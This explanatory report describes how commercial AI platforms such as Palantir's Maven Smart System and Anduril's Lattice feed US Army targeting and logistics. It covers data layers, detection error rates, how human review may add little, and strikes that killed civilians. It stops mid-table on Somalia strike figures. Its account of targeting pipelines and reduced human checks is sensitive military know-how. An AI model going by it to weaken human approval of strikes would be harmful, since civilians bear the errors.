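# Commercial AI in US Army targeting and logistics decisions

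## The platforms and how the Army came to use them

The United States Army uses commercial software to help its people decide what to attack and with which weapon, and to keep track of the ammunition, spare parts and transport that an attack depends on. A handful of companies supply it. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the Pentagon's main platform for targeting. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, runs the data system beneath the Army's new command network. Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic provide language models: AI trained on large amounts of text that answers questions, summarises and drafts. The oldest of these arrangements grew out of Project Maven, a programme that the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply AI to military intelligence. (The Pentagon, formally the Department of Defense, has also called itself the Department of War since 2025.)

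Nearly all of this software is decision support, meaning that it gathers data and proposes or ranks options, and a person then decides. A platform might draw a box around a truck on a video feed, list the aircraft that could hit it and put the quickest at the top, but somebody still has to accept the box, pick the aircraft and give the order. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select a target and attack it with no further human action once someone has switched it on.

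The journalist Katrina Manson, who interviewed Maven insiders and opponents for a 2026 book on the project, quotes an officer who described approving the algorithm's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) argues that such detections let people take a smaller part in targeting and so bring it closer to full automation. Gen. Chris Donahue, who commanded the Army corps that did most to turn Maven towards targeting, agreed that Maven was a weapons system and expected that "all this stuff will become automated".

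In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official worried that it would be "a big deal" if commanders began to run targeting from the platform itself, rather than using it to generate targets for people to review. A reader can learn from the term "decision support" who holds the authority to act, but very little about how much thought goes into each use of that authority.

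### Who does what

The Army, like the other services, recruits, trains and equips forces, but it generally leaves directing wars to the combatant commands. These are eleven joint headquarters that draw their forces from all the services. Each covers a region, such as the Middle East for Central Command, or a function, such as transport. An Army analyst may therefore learn a platform in an Army unit and then use it in a strike under Central Command's orders. By March 2026 every combatant command was using the Maven Smart System (MSS), the Palantir platform that came out of Project Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

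The Army also manages the contracts. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that in a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered all MSS contracts to move to an existing Army agreement. The same memo gave oversight of the platform to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), a Pentagon office that has sat under the undersecretary for research and engineering since August 2025. Separate organisations therefore buy MSS, oversee it and use it in combat, so anyone trying to find out who is responsible for a bad recommendation may have to ask all three.

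The office that oversees MSS has since become less transparent. The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), after a presidential order that agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The office kept its programmes, including MSS, and most documents about MSS still use the older name. But Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website listed only two officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directed the MSS programme, and an anonymous source said that the Army colonel who had directed it no longer did. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that who runs a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail".

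### From labelling video to a targeting platform

Project Maven began because US drones filmed far more video during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan than trained analysts could watch, and some footage went entirely unreviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel working at the Pentagon, proposed using computer vision, which is AI that finds and labels objects in images and video. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. In the demonstration that followed, according to Kraus, the software put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The demonstration convinced Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, who approved the project in April 2017.

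AI reached the field in Somalia by the end of the year, as Work had wanted. The special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help they later found some value in it, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. At this stage, more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong. A tool that is wrong most of the time can still be useful, but only if a person checks each alert and it occasionally detects something people would have missed.

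Google was one of the early suppliers. In 2018 its employees discovered the company's part in Project Maven and protested. Google decided not to renew its contract and published principles that included a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. According to Kraus, Google's algorithms went on supporting work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, although writers usually date the company's withdrawal to 2018. The Maven team then kept using the algorithms while another company maintained them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Google dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance less than seven years after making it, and in 2026 it agreed to provide its technology on the Pentagon's classified networks. The project lost a supplier for some years because of the protest, but the military kept the technology, and other companies, including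 Microsoft and Amazon, were willing to do the work.

Palantir became the main company on the project soon afterwards, though its job was different from Google's. Cukor had helped bring its data platform to US forces in Afghanistan in 2011, where it combined scattered records and once showed that troops had raided a single location at least 20 times. Early Maven users saw the AI's detections in whatever program they already used to watch drone video. From 2018 Cukor worked with Palantir, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and a few others on a dedicated platform to show video, detections and other data together. Palantir's prototype largely won out and became MSS. The two names are still confused, but Maven is the wider programme, including its image-recognition models, and MSS is the platform that displays their output alongside many other feeds.

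The Army's involvement began in 2020, when the 18th Airborne Corps started testing whether MSS could help directly with targeting. By May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the corps was regularly passing the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest", often with an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The label avoided suggesting that the United States was itself fighting Russia. Kraus reports that, with Maven's help, the corps shared 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Ukrainian forces did the firing, so these figures measure how many candidate targets an American headquarters could produce, not how many were correct.

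MSS then spread to all the services, and NATO acquired its own version in the spring of 2025. The software expanded from identifying objects in video to putting many kinds of data on one shared map, tracking moving targets and recommending available weapons. In public demonstrations, a user goes from a detection to a strike order without leaving the platform. Control of the work had split around 2022 between the CDAO, which paid for the MSS licences and managed the platform's text functions, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced the computer-vision models. In his memo, Feinberg put oversight of MSS back under one office and set out to make the platform a permanent programme.

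### The main systems in Army hands

MSS serves the widest range of decisions. Analysts use it to judge whether an object is a possible target, and commanders and their staffs use it to compare ways of striking and to follow a battle. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that, according to the head of the CDAO, MSS now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting across the Pentagon.

Army Vantage, another Palantir product, is used for slower decisions. It combines the Army's records on soldiers, equipment and money, and headquarters use it to judge which units are ready to deploy and what they lack.

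The Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, or TITAN, is a vehicle-mounted intelligence ground station. It takes in data from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground sensors and turns them into target recommendations, mainly for long-range artillery and missiles. Palantir leads the work and Anduril builds much of the hardware. *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Army has ten prototypes and expects eight more stations within 18 months.

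Maj. Dell Barnes, a product manager for TITAN, told reporters that there would always be a human "on the loop". As Lawrence explains, that phrase means a system can run by itself within set limits while a person watches and may step in. But Barnes also said that the analyst would always be the one to approve a target before it goes to the units that might fire on it. If the analyst does nothing, a recommendation goes forward under the first arrangement but stops under the second. The workflow Barnes described, in which analysts approve or deny each recommendation, fits the second, stricter arrangement.

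Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's new network, data and software system for corps and divisions, its largest fighting formations. It will replace separate systems for artillery and missile fire, logistics and airspace, so that a commander deciding where to move or which unit should fire uses the same data as the people arranging fuel and clearing airspace. Its data layer, which in the prototype is Anduril's Lattice, puts data from many sources into a common form that every application can use. In July 2026 the Army tried NGC2 at division scale in a ten-day exercise in California with about 10,000 participants. Army officials then declared it "ready to scale". *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Patrick Ellis, the general whose division used it, called it "functional but not optimized" and said that his soldiers would spend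 the next year refining how they fight with it.

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's general chatbot service for drafting, summarising and searching documents. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and versions of ChatGPT and Grok have since joined it. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force had adopted GenAI.mil as their preferred general AI system. The military's ChatGPT went live on 31 August 2026 for work with controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but to which the government restricts access, according to Oliverio (2026), in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*. GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week that September, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

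GenAI.mil is far bigger than MSS and further from the battlefield. MSS runs on classified networks, where it has used Anthropic's Claude as its language model, an arrangement now in dispute. A soldier who asks Gemini to tidy up a memo and an analyst who queries a map of possible targets both count as AI users, so a combined headcount gives little information about targeting.

### How many people use MSS

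When the Pentagon signed its main MSS contract in May 2024, it planned to reach thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By May 2025 the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users, according to CSIS. James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, said at a conference in September 2026 that the number had grown from about 50,000 that January to more than 100,000. He linked the jump to Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

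The war probably brought in users, but it can't explain all the growth, because use had already multiplied by about two and a half in the eight months before January 2026. It roughly doubled in the eight months after. The earlier growth almost exactly matches Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. All of these are round numbers from people with a stake in the platform's success, and they cover the whole department, with no separate count for the Army. Mazol did not say whether a "user" is someone who works in MSS every day or someone who has an account.

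### Who formally decides

At every step from finding a target to sending the ammunition, formal authority rests with a person. Public demonstrations of MSS can obscure this because they show a single "user" who picks an aircraft and orders the strike. In a real headquarters, the person at the keyboard is often carrying out a decision made by a commander or an officer the commander has authorised to make it. In the second row of the table, vetting means checking that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current, and validation means checking that attacking the target would be lawful and serve the commander's aims.

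| Decision | What the software offers | Who formally makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Find a possible target | Labelled objects in images and video; recommended targets | An intelligence analyst, who accepts or rejects the label or recommendation |
| Check the target | Imagery and records about it in one place | Intelligence staff vet it; the commander or an authorised officer validates it, with legal advice |
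| Match a weapon to it | A ranked list of available aircraft or weapons | The commander with authority to strike, or an authorised officer, on the staff's advice |
| Plan an operation | Draft courses of action and documents | The commander, after the staff has compared the options |
| Supply the force | Data on stocks, repairs and readiness | Logistics officers, within priorities that the commander sets |

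## How a platform turns data into a recommendation

A recommendation passes through several layers of software before it reaches an analyst or commander. In the Maven Smart System, sensor feeds and documents enter a data layer, which turns them into common records of things such as units, buildings and vehicles. Computer-vision models label objects in the imagery, ranking software compares ways of striking them, and a language model answers questions about all the collected data. The user sees the results on a map and acts on them there.

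In a hypothetical case, a drone films a truck carrying irrigation pipes, parked beside a long, low shed. The shed was part of a military depot that closed three years ago, when a farm cooperative took it over. A few minutes after the drone films the truck, an officer's map shows a missile launcher next to a military depot and lists three aircraft that could hit the launcher. The two errors enter at different layers, and on the map they look like any other entry.

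Much of the technical detail comes from the companies' own documentation, which is good evidence of what the products do but not of how well they work. Unpublished Palantir papers reviewed by CSIS describe MSS as running on "the Palantir Platform", so the company's public manuals are a reasonable guide to its components, though they don't show which settings the Pentagon has chosen.

### The feeds

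Central Command's version of MSS drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Sources that may be relevant to a target include drone video, ground radar, intercepted signals, documents and synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar echoes. Many sensors had their own data formats, so analysts used to consult several unconnected systems, and some worked from printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor, Maven's founding director, estimated from memory that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

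Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said in March 2026 that work now done in MSS had needed "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that by September the Pentagon's AI chief was putting the number at "six, eight, ten". *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (U.S. Army) names one older system whose tasks MSS automates, the Command Post Computing Environment. The count of older systems is rough, and the 179 figure also needs care because it counts sources, and a live video feed and a folder of reports updated once a month could each count as one.

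The drone sends video of the truck along with the time and the drone's own position, which software can use to estimate the truck's location. Nobody has confirmed anything at this stage. The original footage should stay on file with the sensor's name and the time, because every later claim about the truck depends on it.

A missing source is the easiest error to overlook here. If a radar that would have shown the truck driving in from a market town is out of service, the map will show no track, and ground that no sensor covered can look the same as ground where nothing moved. Palantir's software can send an alert when a feed stops sending data, but someone has to set up the alert, and someone has to tell the analyst.

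### From rows to objects

A platform can combine a radar feed with a spreadsheet of buildings by treating both as descriptions of things in the world. Palantir calls its way of doing this an "ontology". Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs*, which a language model drafted and the company's engineers reviewed, describes the steps for Foundry, its main data product. Connectors bring data in from the source systems and store it as datasets, which are usually tables. Small programs called transforms clean the tables. The ontology then turns each row into an object, such as a particular aircraft, and each column into a property of that object, such as its type or location. Links record how objects relate to one another.

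The ontology also defines actions, which are the changes a user may make to an object, and functions, which are code that computes something from the objects. Palantir's *Ontology building* describes the result as, in many settings, a "digital twin" of the organisation, a working model that people can change as well as read.

Palantir publishes a ready-made set of object types for military customers, including units, facilities, equipment and ammunition types, and several kinds of intelligence. In one of Palantir's examples, a unit needs 20 sets of night-vision goggles. The record of that need holds an identifier for the unit and another for the goggles, so a program can look up who needs what. Other companies' applications can use the same objects through shared templates. Palantir explains that a program that maps a unit's major equipment can refer to one template that includes a position,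 so it doesn't need separate code for every type of vehicle.

This is probably the most valuable part of the platform, and the part its users see least. Once the platform represents the shed as an object in its data, the imagery analyst, the planner and the lawyer can all work from one record of it, so they also share any errors in it.

In the invented case the shed's row still reads "vehicle depot". The row is complete and correctly formatted. Foundry can enforce rules on data, for instance that a column must never be empty or that values must fall within a range, and it can block an update that breaks them. A rule like that would catch a shed with no latitude, but it wouldn't catch a depot that has become a cooperative. Freshness checks have a similar gap, since the whole buildings table may have updated this morning although nobody has looked at this particular building for three years.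 The date that matters is when a person last checked the building, and it needs a column of its own. Another agency's database may already list the cooperative, but that helps only if someone has connected it.

The platform creates one object for each row, so if a radar and the drone each report the truck under a separate identifier, the platform lists two trucks until a person or a program merges them. An analyst could count two vehicles, or could take the second record as independent confirmation of the first. Merging can also introduce errors. If a program joins the truck to the track of a real launcher that passed an hour earlier, it adds the launcher's history to the truck's record.

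An analyst should therefore confirm any merge that a target depends on, and the platform should record which entries the merge joined and who or what joined them. Foundry keeps what Palantir calls data lineage, a trace of how each dataset came about and what logic produced it. An investigator could use it to trace the word "depot" back to the buildings table, but would need another source to check whether the table was right.

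### The label and the target record

Computer-vision models search the drone's video and put a yellow box around anything they recognise as a possible target. An analyst then accepts or rejects the label. The models can come from many suppliers. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) counted at least 21 software and AI companies that took part in developing MSS with the 18th Airborne Corps, and interviewees put the number as high as 70. Saying that "the AI" labelled a target therefore doesn't identify which company's model did so, or which version.

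Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed a detection algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and that they had worked with the developers to improve it. This worked well, but it depended on soldiers who had seen enough correct and incorrect boxes to notice the difference, which is harder for someone who joined the shift an hour ago. Once accepted, a detection's label becomes a property in the data layer. Even if the model gave "launcher" only a middling score, the next program to read the record may get the label without the score.

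In Stanley's demonstration, which Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* transcribes, three mouse clicks move a detection into the targeting workflow, where it becomes a card on a board like those in office task-tracking software. Palantir's *Create Target*, a manual page for programmers, lists the default columns as identified, prioritised, in coordination, in execution and complete. According to Palantir's brochure *Target Workbench* (2023), the board can require approvals, log every change to a target, warn users about ageing intelligence and connect to a no-strike list, which names places that forces must not attack. Customers configure these features, so a buyer has to ask which ones are switched on.

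According to the manual page, a program needs to supply only a name, a board, a column and security settings to create a target record. The location is optional, as is a block of fields for "detection reasoning", which can hold the algorithm's name, the model, the instructions someone gave it, a written explanation and the time. The truck's record should have all of those fields filled in, along with the video frame and the name of the analyst who accepted the label. An organisation can require this through its own rules, but the basic software will accept a record without it.

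The software returns an error if a target takes its live location from any object other than the one it stands for. This check prevents a card for one truck from following another truck's position. It can't help when the object itself is a false merge, because then the identifiers match.

### Ranking the options

The ranking software takes the approved target and a list of available aircraft and weapons, works out how each would perform and puts them in order. Public demonstrations show it comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The version that Flecto transcribes also considers munitions and how well each option matches the commander's attack guidance, and users can configure the criteria. The demonstrations do not show the formula used to rank the options.

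Suppose a jet could reach the truck in six minutes but is low on fuel, an armed drone would need nine minutes and has fuel for hours, and a helicopter would need fourteen. The platform ranks the jet first if it sorts by time, but the drone first if it gives fuel enough weight. Because the weights can change the ranking for the same truck, a reviewer needs to know who set them and when.

Earlier errors have larger effects at this stage. Palantir's *Target Priority* defines priority as a whole number assigned to a type of target on a high-payoff target list, which contains the enemy assets whose loss would most help the commander's plan. An object's priority therefore depends on its label. A launcher may be near the top of the list and a farm truck isn't on it, so mislabeling the truck as a launcher both makes it a target and moves it up the queue.

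The officer confirms the choice of weapon but may not notice that an option is out of date or missing. For example, a jet's fuel reading may predate its last manoeuvre, or an allied aircraft's data may never have reached the platform. A list of strike assets also omits the option of waiting another ten minutes and looking again. The record should keep the complete list as the officer saw it, with the age of each input, as well as the chosen option.

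How much happens after that confirmation depends on the customer. In May 2026 interviews for Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Palantir representatives described a set-up in which a person approves a target and the software carries the information through to the weapon. In their example, the platform sends a message over Link 16, a military data link, directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence work, said that a human stays in the loop and that the system can adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within the law. The interviews show that the number of human confirmations is partly configurable, but they do not show that the US Army works this way.

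### The language model's place

Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP, connects language models to the data layer. When a user asks a question, AIP can send it to a model along with documents, object data or the results of a function, and the model uses these to write an answer. The model doesn't need to have learned about the shed in training, but its answer depends on AIP finding the right records.

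CSIS lists three AIP tools in MSS. Maven Threads lets users question and analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants equipped with an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets people build functions around a language model without writing code. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also find patterns across time in thousands of computer-vision detections.

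An analyst might ask what is known about the shed. AIP retrieves two old reports that call it a depot but misses a recent one that mentions the cooperative, so the model writes a clear paragraph about a depot. The paragraph may accurately summarize what the model received. To catch the mistake, the analyst has to open the reports, check their dates and consider whether there are others. The record should include the question, the documents AIP retrieved, the model version and the answer. Palantir's commercial documentation describes logs and an execution history that could supply much of this.

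The Logic tool raises a more serious concern because, according to Palantir, a function built with it can edit the ontology instead of returning an answer. If it edits the shed's description, the model's sentence becomes a property available to the map, the ranking software and the next language-model query. The platform should mark such an edit as machine-written, and a person should approve it before anything about a target depends on it.

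The model behind these tools can change while the tools stay the same. MSS used Claude, and DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October 2026. After a switch, the same question about the same shed may get a different answer, which is another reason to store the model's version. A later section covers how well language models do staff work.

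### The map

The officer does not see these layers separately. Palantir's papers list six baseline capabilities for MSS, though CSIS describes the list as incomplete. The first two are managing the battle as a whole and managing the individual targets in it. The third uses AI to help a staff plan and carry out strikes on targets the staff has prepared in advance. The fourth is labeling by computer vision, and the fifth is generative AI, which here means the language-model tools. The sixth, machine-assisted disclosure, helps officials decide which intelligence they may share with allies, using a library of policies that a language model can search. The list mixes tasks a headquarters performs with techniques for performing them, so it is a poor guide to how much of any task the software does.

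Two officers may also see different maps. Probasco reports that MSS restricts data and adapts its screens to each user's role and clearance, which let NATO members join a 2023 exercise. The same feature could keep an analyst's doubts about the truck from the person who approves the strike, if those doubts are in a report above that person's clearance.

The data on the screen also vary in age. Palantir's *Add Ontology data to Gaia*, a guide to one of the company's map applications, describes several ways to put objects on a map. One suits large amounts of data that update in real time, and another ensures that a layer changes when someone adds or removes an object. How current a symbol is therefore depends partly on a choice that an administrator made months earlier. The officer confirms the picture as a whole at this stage, and a copy of the screen at that moment, with the age of each symbol,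 would settle a later dispute.

### How NGC2 differs

MSS grew by connecting existing sources to one platform, while Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) starts with the network and the devices soldiers carry. In Modern War Institute's *Our Network Can't Be the First Obstacle in the Fight*, James Mingus, a retired general and former vice chief of staff of the Army, writes that Army networks had grown piecemeal into seventeen separate battle command systems. NGC2 has four layers. Infrastructure is the hardware, transport moves information between units, the data layer gives everyone the same sources, and applications are the software soldiers see.

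Anduril leads the data layer, but other companies built parts of it. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry together move data between field units and the cloud, while Raft supplies registries and tools for converting data. Another overlap with MSS is Palantir's Target Workbench, which a division ran on Anduril's network at a live-fire exercise in 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2*. A fault in a shared Palantir component could therefore affect both systems.

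The applications come from a much larger group. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) counted more than 40 of them, from over 60 vendors. Ceder's *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026) reported that the Army hired nine companies in October 2026 to build applications for the system, including General Dynamics Mission Systems, Onebrief and Rune Technologies. Detection can be a separate product too. ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025) describes an Anduril drone supplying the video while software from another company, Striveworks, supports the object detection. The common data layer makes this mixture possible, but it also allows a wrong label from one company to reach another company's planning tool.

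Lattice stores each thing in the world as an "entity". According to Anduril's *Entities overview*, every entity needs an identifier, a marker that it is live, the name of the software connection that created it and normally an expiry time less than 30 days away. Lattice deletes the entity when that time passes. A sample aircraft track in the manual lasts five minutes and a sample radar ten days. This is a sensible defence against stale records. The truck would disappear from the map soon after the drone stopped reporting it, though it might still be there. But developers can switch off expiry for long-lived entities such as areas on the map, so if someone drew the old depot as a permanent area, it could stay there for years.

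Lattice detects an update by a change in the source's time stamp, not by comparing the whole record, so a correction that arrives with the old time stamp may go unnoticed. Both "possible person" and "person" are valid labels, so any doubt is lost unless the source passes it on. Anduril also tells programmers to expect incomplete entities. Its *Get entity* lists optional fields for uncertainty about location, for links between entities that may be the same thing, and for where a manual change came from. An investigator would want this information about the truck, but a connection can leave the fields empty.

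The largest technical difference is what happens when communications fail. Each vehicle, command post or even soldier can be a node that publishes data and subscribes to data from others. Anduril's *Principles* tells developers to assume the network may be unavailable at times, so that software keeps working with whatever it has nearby. According to an Anduril account published by ASDNews (2026), the Army cut a unit's satellite, commercial and headquarters links during an exercise, and information still flowed locally. At a later trial, according to Axios, some soldiers lost access to parts of the system, and some kept whiteboard maps as backups while they learned to use their tablets. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the next user is I Corps, whose units in the Pacific may be thousands of miles apart with intermittent communications.

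A unit that keeps working while cut off does not receive corrections. Headquarters may learn at noon that the shed belongs to a cooperative and fix the record, while a battalion with no link continues to see a depot until the evening. Its officers would be confirming outdated data that the system had displayed correctly. Each node therefore needs to keep its own log of what it displayed and when. If investigators had only the headquarters copy, they would find a correct record of the shed and might wrongly conclude that the battalion had ignored it.

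## Finding and identifying targets

In the previous section's example, a computer-vision model mislabelled a farm truck as a missile launcher. To build such a model, people first draw a box around each object in thousands of images and label it. The untrained model then predicts its own boxes and labels. A program measures how far each prediction is from the human answer and adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring the next prediction a little closer. After many rounds, engineers test the model on labelled images that they kept out of the training. One Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book.

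A model trained on images from one place may fail in another, because training can link a label to anything that tends to appear with the object, including the background. Maven models succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Early versions labelled clouds as flying school buses, trees as people and rocks as buildings. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

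The usual remedy is to retrain the model on more images from the area where it will be used. In an interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, Manson described how the Americans supporting Ukraine gathered satellite images of the Russian tanks heading for Kyiv and pressed Microsoft and Amazon to retrain the algorithms overnight (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). With retraining that fast, the model may change from one day to the next. An accuracy figure therefore applies to one version of a model on one kind of terrain, and a buyer given a single percentage for "Maven" should ask which version was tested and where.

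### Scores and thresholds

A typical model draws a box around each object it detects and gives the box a label and a score between 0 and 1. For example, it might label a truck "launcher" with a score of 0.62. That score means a 62% chance only if testing has shown that about 62% of boxes with that label and score contain launchers, and a test result from the desert may not hold in snow.

The software then shows the analyst only the boxes that score above an alert threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real launchers but also flags more farm trucks, so setting it well requires deciding whether a missed launcher or a false alarm is worse.

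Engineers measure missed launchers with *recall*, the share of real launchers that the model flags. They measure false alarms with *precision*, the share of the model's alerts that are real launchers.

Suppose drones film 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. The model correctly flags 90% of the launchers, or 90 objects, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 objects. Only about 15% of the analyst's 585 alerts are correct. The table shows what might happen if the threshold for flagging an object changed. All the rates are invented.

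| Threshold | Launchers flagged, of 100 | Other objects flagged, of 9,900 | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Middle | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| High | 70 | 99 | 41% |

At the middle setting, the model sorts 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so a vendor could truthfully call it 95% accurate, but a model that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. Most of the model's alerts are wrong because launchers are rare. About 67% of its alerts would be right in a military convoy where 1,000 of 10,000 objects were launchers, compared with fewer than 2% in a farming district with ten launchers.

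An analyst who only works through the queue of alerts will see the false ones but never the ten launchers that the model missed, because those produce no alert.

### Why a second look may add little

If a second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it keeps 81 of the 90 real launchers and about 25 of the 495 false alerts. About 77% of the remaining alerts are then real launchers, but the two checks together miss 19 launchers.

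The calculation is simpler in odds. Before any check, the odds that a given object is a launcher are 1 to 99. Each check flags 90% of launchers and 5% of other objects, so each flag multiplies the odds by 18. One flag raises them to about 1 to 5.5, and a second raises them to a little better than 3 to 1.

All of this depends on the errors being independent, meaning that an object that fooled the first check is no likelier than any other to fool the second. A reviewer who looks at the model's own box doesn't meet that condition. The 495 false alerts are the harmless objects that look most like launchers from the air, such as trucks loaded with pipes, and many of them will look like launchers to a person too. The reviewer has also already read the word "launcher". If for these reasons the reviewer wrongly accepts 40% of the false alerts, 198 of them survive alongside the 81 real launchers,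 and only 29% of the approved targets are right. If the reviewer accepts everything, the figure stays at 15%. The record would show two checks in every case. (How far people actually defer to machine advice is a matter for experiments, which a later section describes.)

A headquarters can make the second check more independent by hiding the model's label until the reviewer has named the object. It can also mix in images that the model did not flag, which would expose some of the misses. More frames from the same video add little, because the pipes look like a missile tube in all of them. A radar track or a different angle adds more. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a study for the research organisation CNA, describes a helicopter crew that saw two people digging in a road and suspected a bomb. The crew had no pressing need to fire, so they moved to another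 vantage point and saw that the two people were children.

### The published accuracy figures

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Bloomberg's reporting in 2024. According to York (2024), in *NYT*, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven, and Maven's figure fell to 30% in snow. Another account of Bloomberg's reporting, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, attributes the results to tests and describes the people as analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. It adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate dropped elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), which says accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain like western Iraq.

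These numbers are hard to use even as a record of past performance. "Correctly identifies a tank 60% of the time" appears to describe recall, but without a false-alarm rate, nobody can work out how many alerts were correct. The comparison with soldiers also leaves out time. *Point, click, destroy* recounts a case in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the view of a drone that was about to strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in under a second.

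Older figures vary even more. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a claim that an algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into its first combat trials. Kraus reported an error rate of more than half for Somalia. Both figures could be true of one model, just as the model in the example above has 95% accuracy but 15% precision.

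The 2024 figures can't describe the models in use now, but writers keep citing them because they have nothing better. Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* was still quoting the 60% and 30% in March 2026, and Manson said that month that the public needed concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it isn't. Her book reports that well into the war in Ukraine, Maven still averaged ten false detections per square kilometre. At that rate, analysts searching a ten-by-ten-kilometre area would have to reject 1,000 false detections.

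### The vehicle at Barisha

A model can also label an object correctly without establishing whether it should be attacked. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the American surveillance was pointed at the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

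A man named Barakat later told the broadcaster NPR that he had been in the vehicle with two friends, on the way home from work at an olive press. He lost his right arm, and both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

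If Barakat's account is right, the computer vision model detected a vehicle that was really there, and any test of the model would have scored the detection as correct. But the label "vehicle" did not show who was inside or whether they threatened the raid. Without the alert, the Americans might never have noticed the three men. Better recall gave the commander one more object to judge in the middle of a raid, with no information to make that judgement easier. It remains unclear how much the alert influenced the decision.

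Fixed sites raise a related problem, since a model may correctly label a building whose use has changed.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi also looked for a wider pattern. The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, published his analysis on 18 November 2026. He chose Somalia, where Maven arrived at the Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting, which Shabibi (2026) cites in *Maven's dawn*. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007. Much of its information from before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which gathered it over nine years, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*.

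Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) compares figures for the two years up to Maven's arrival with those for the two years after it.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
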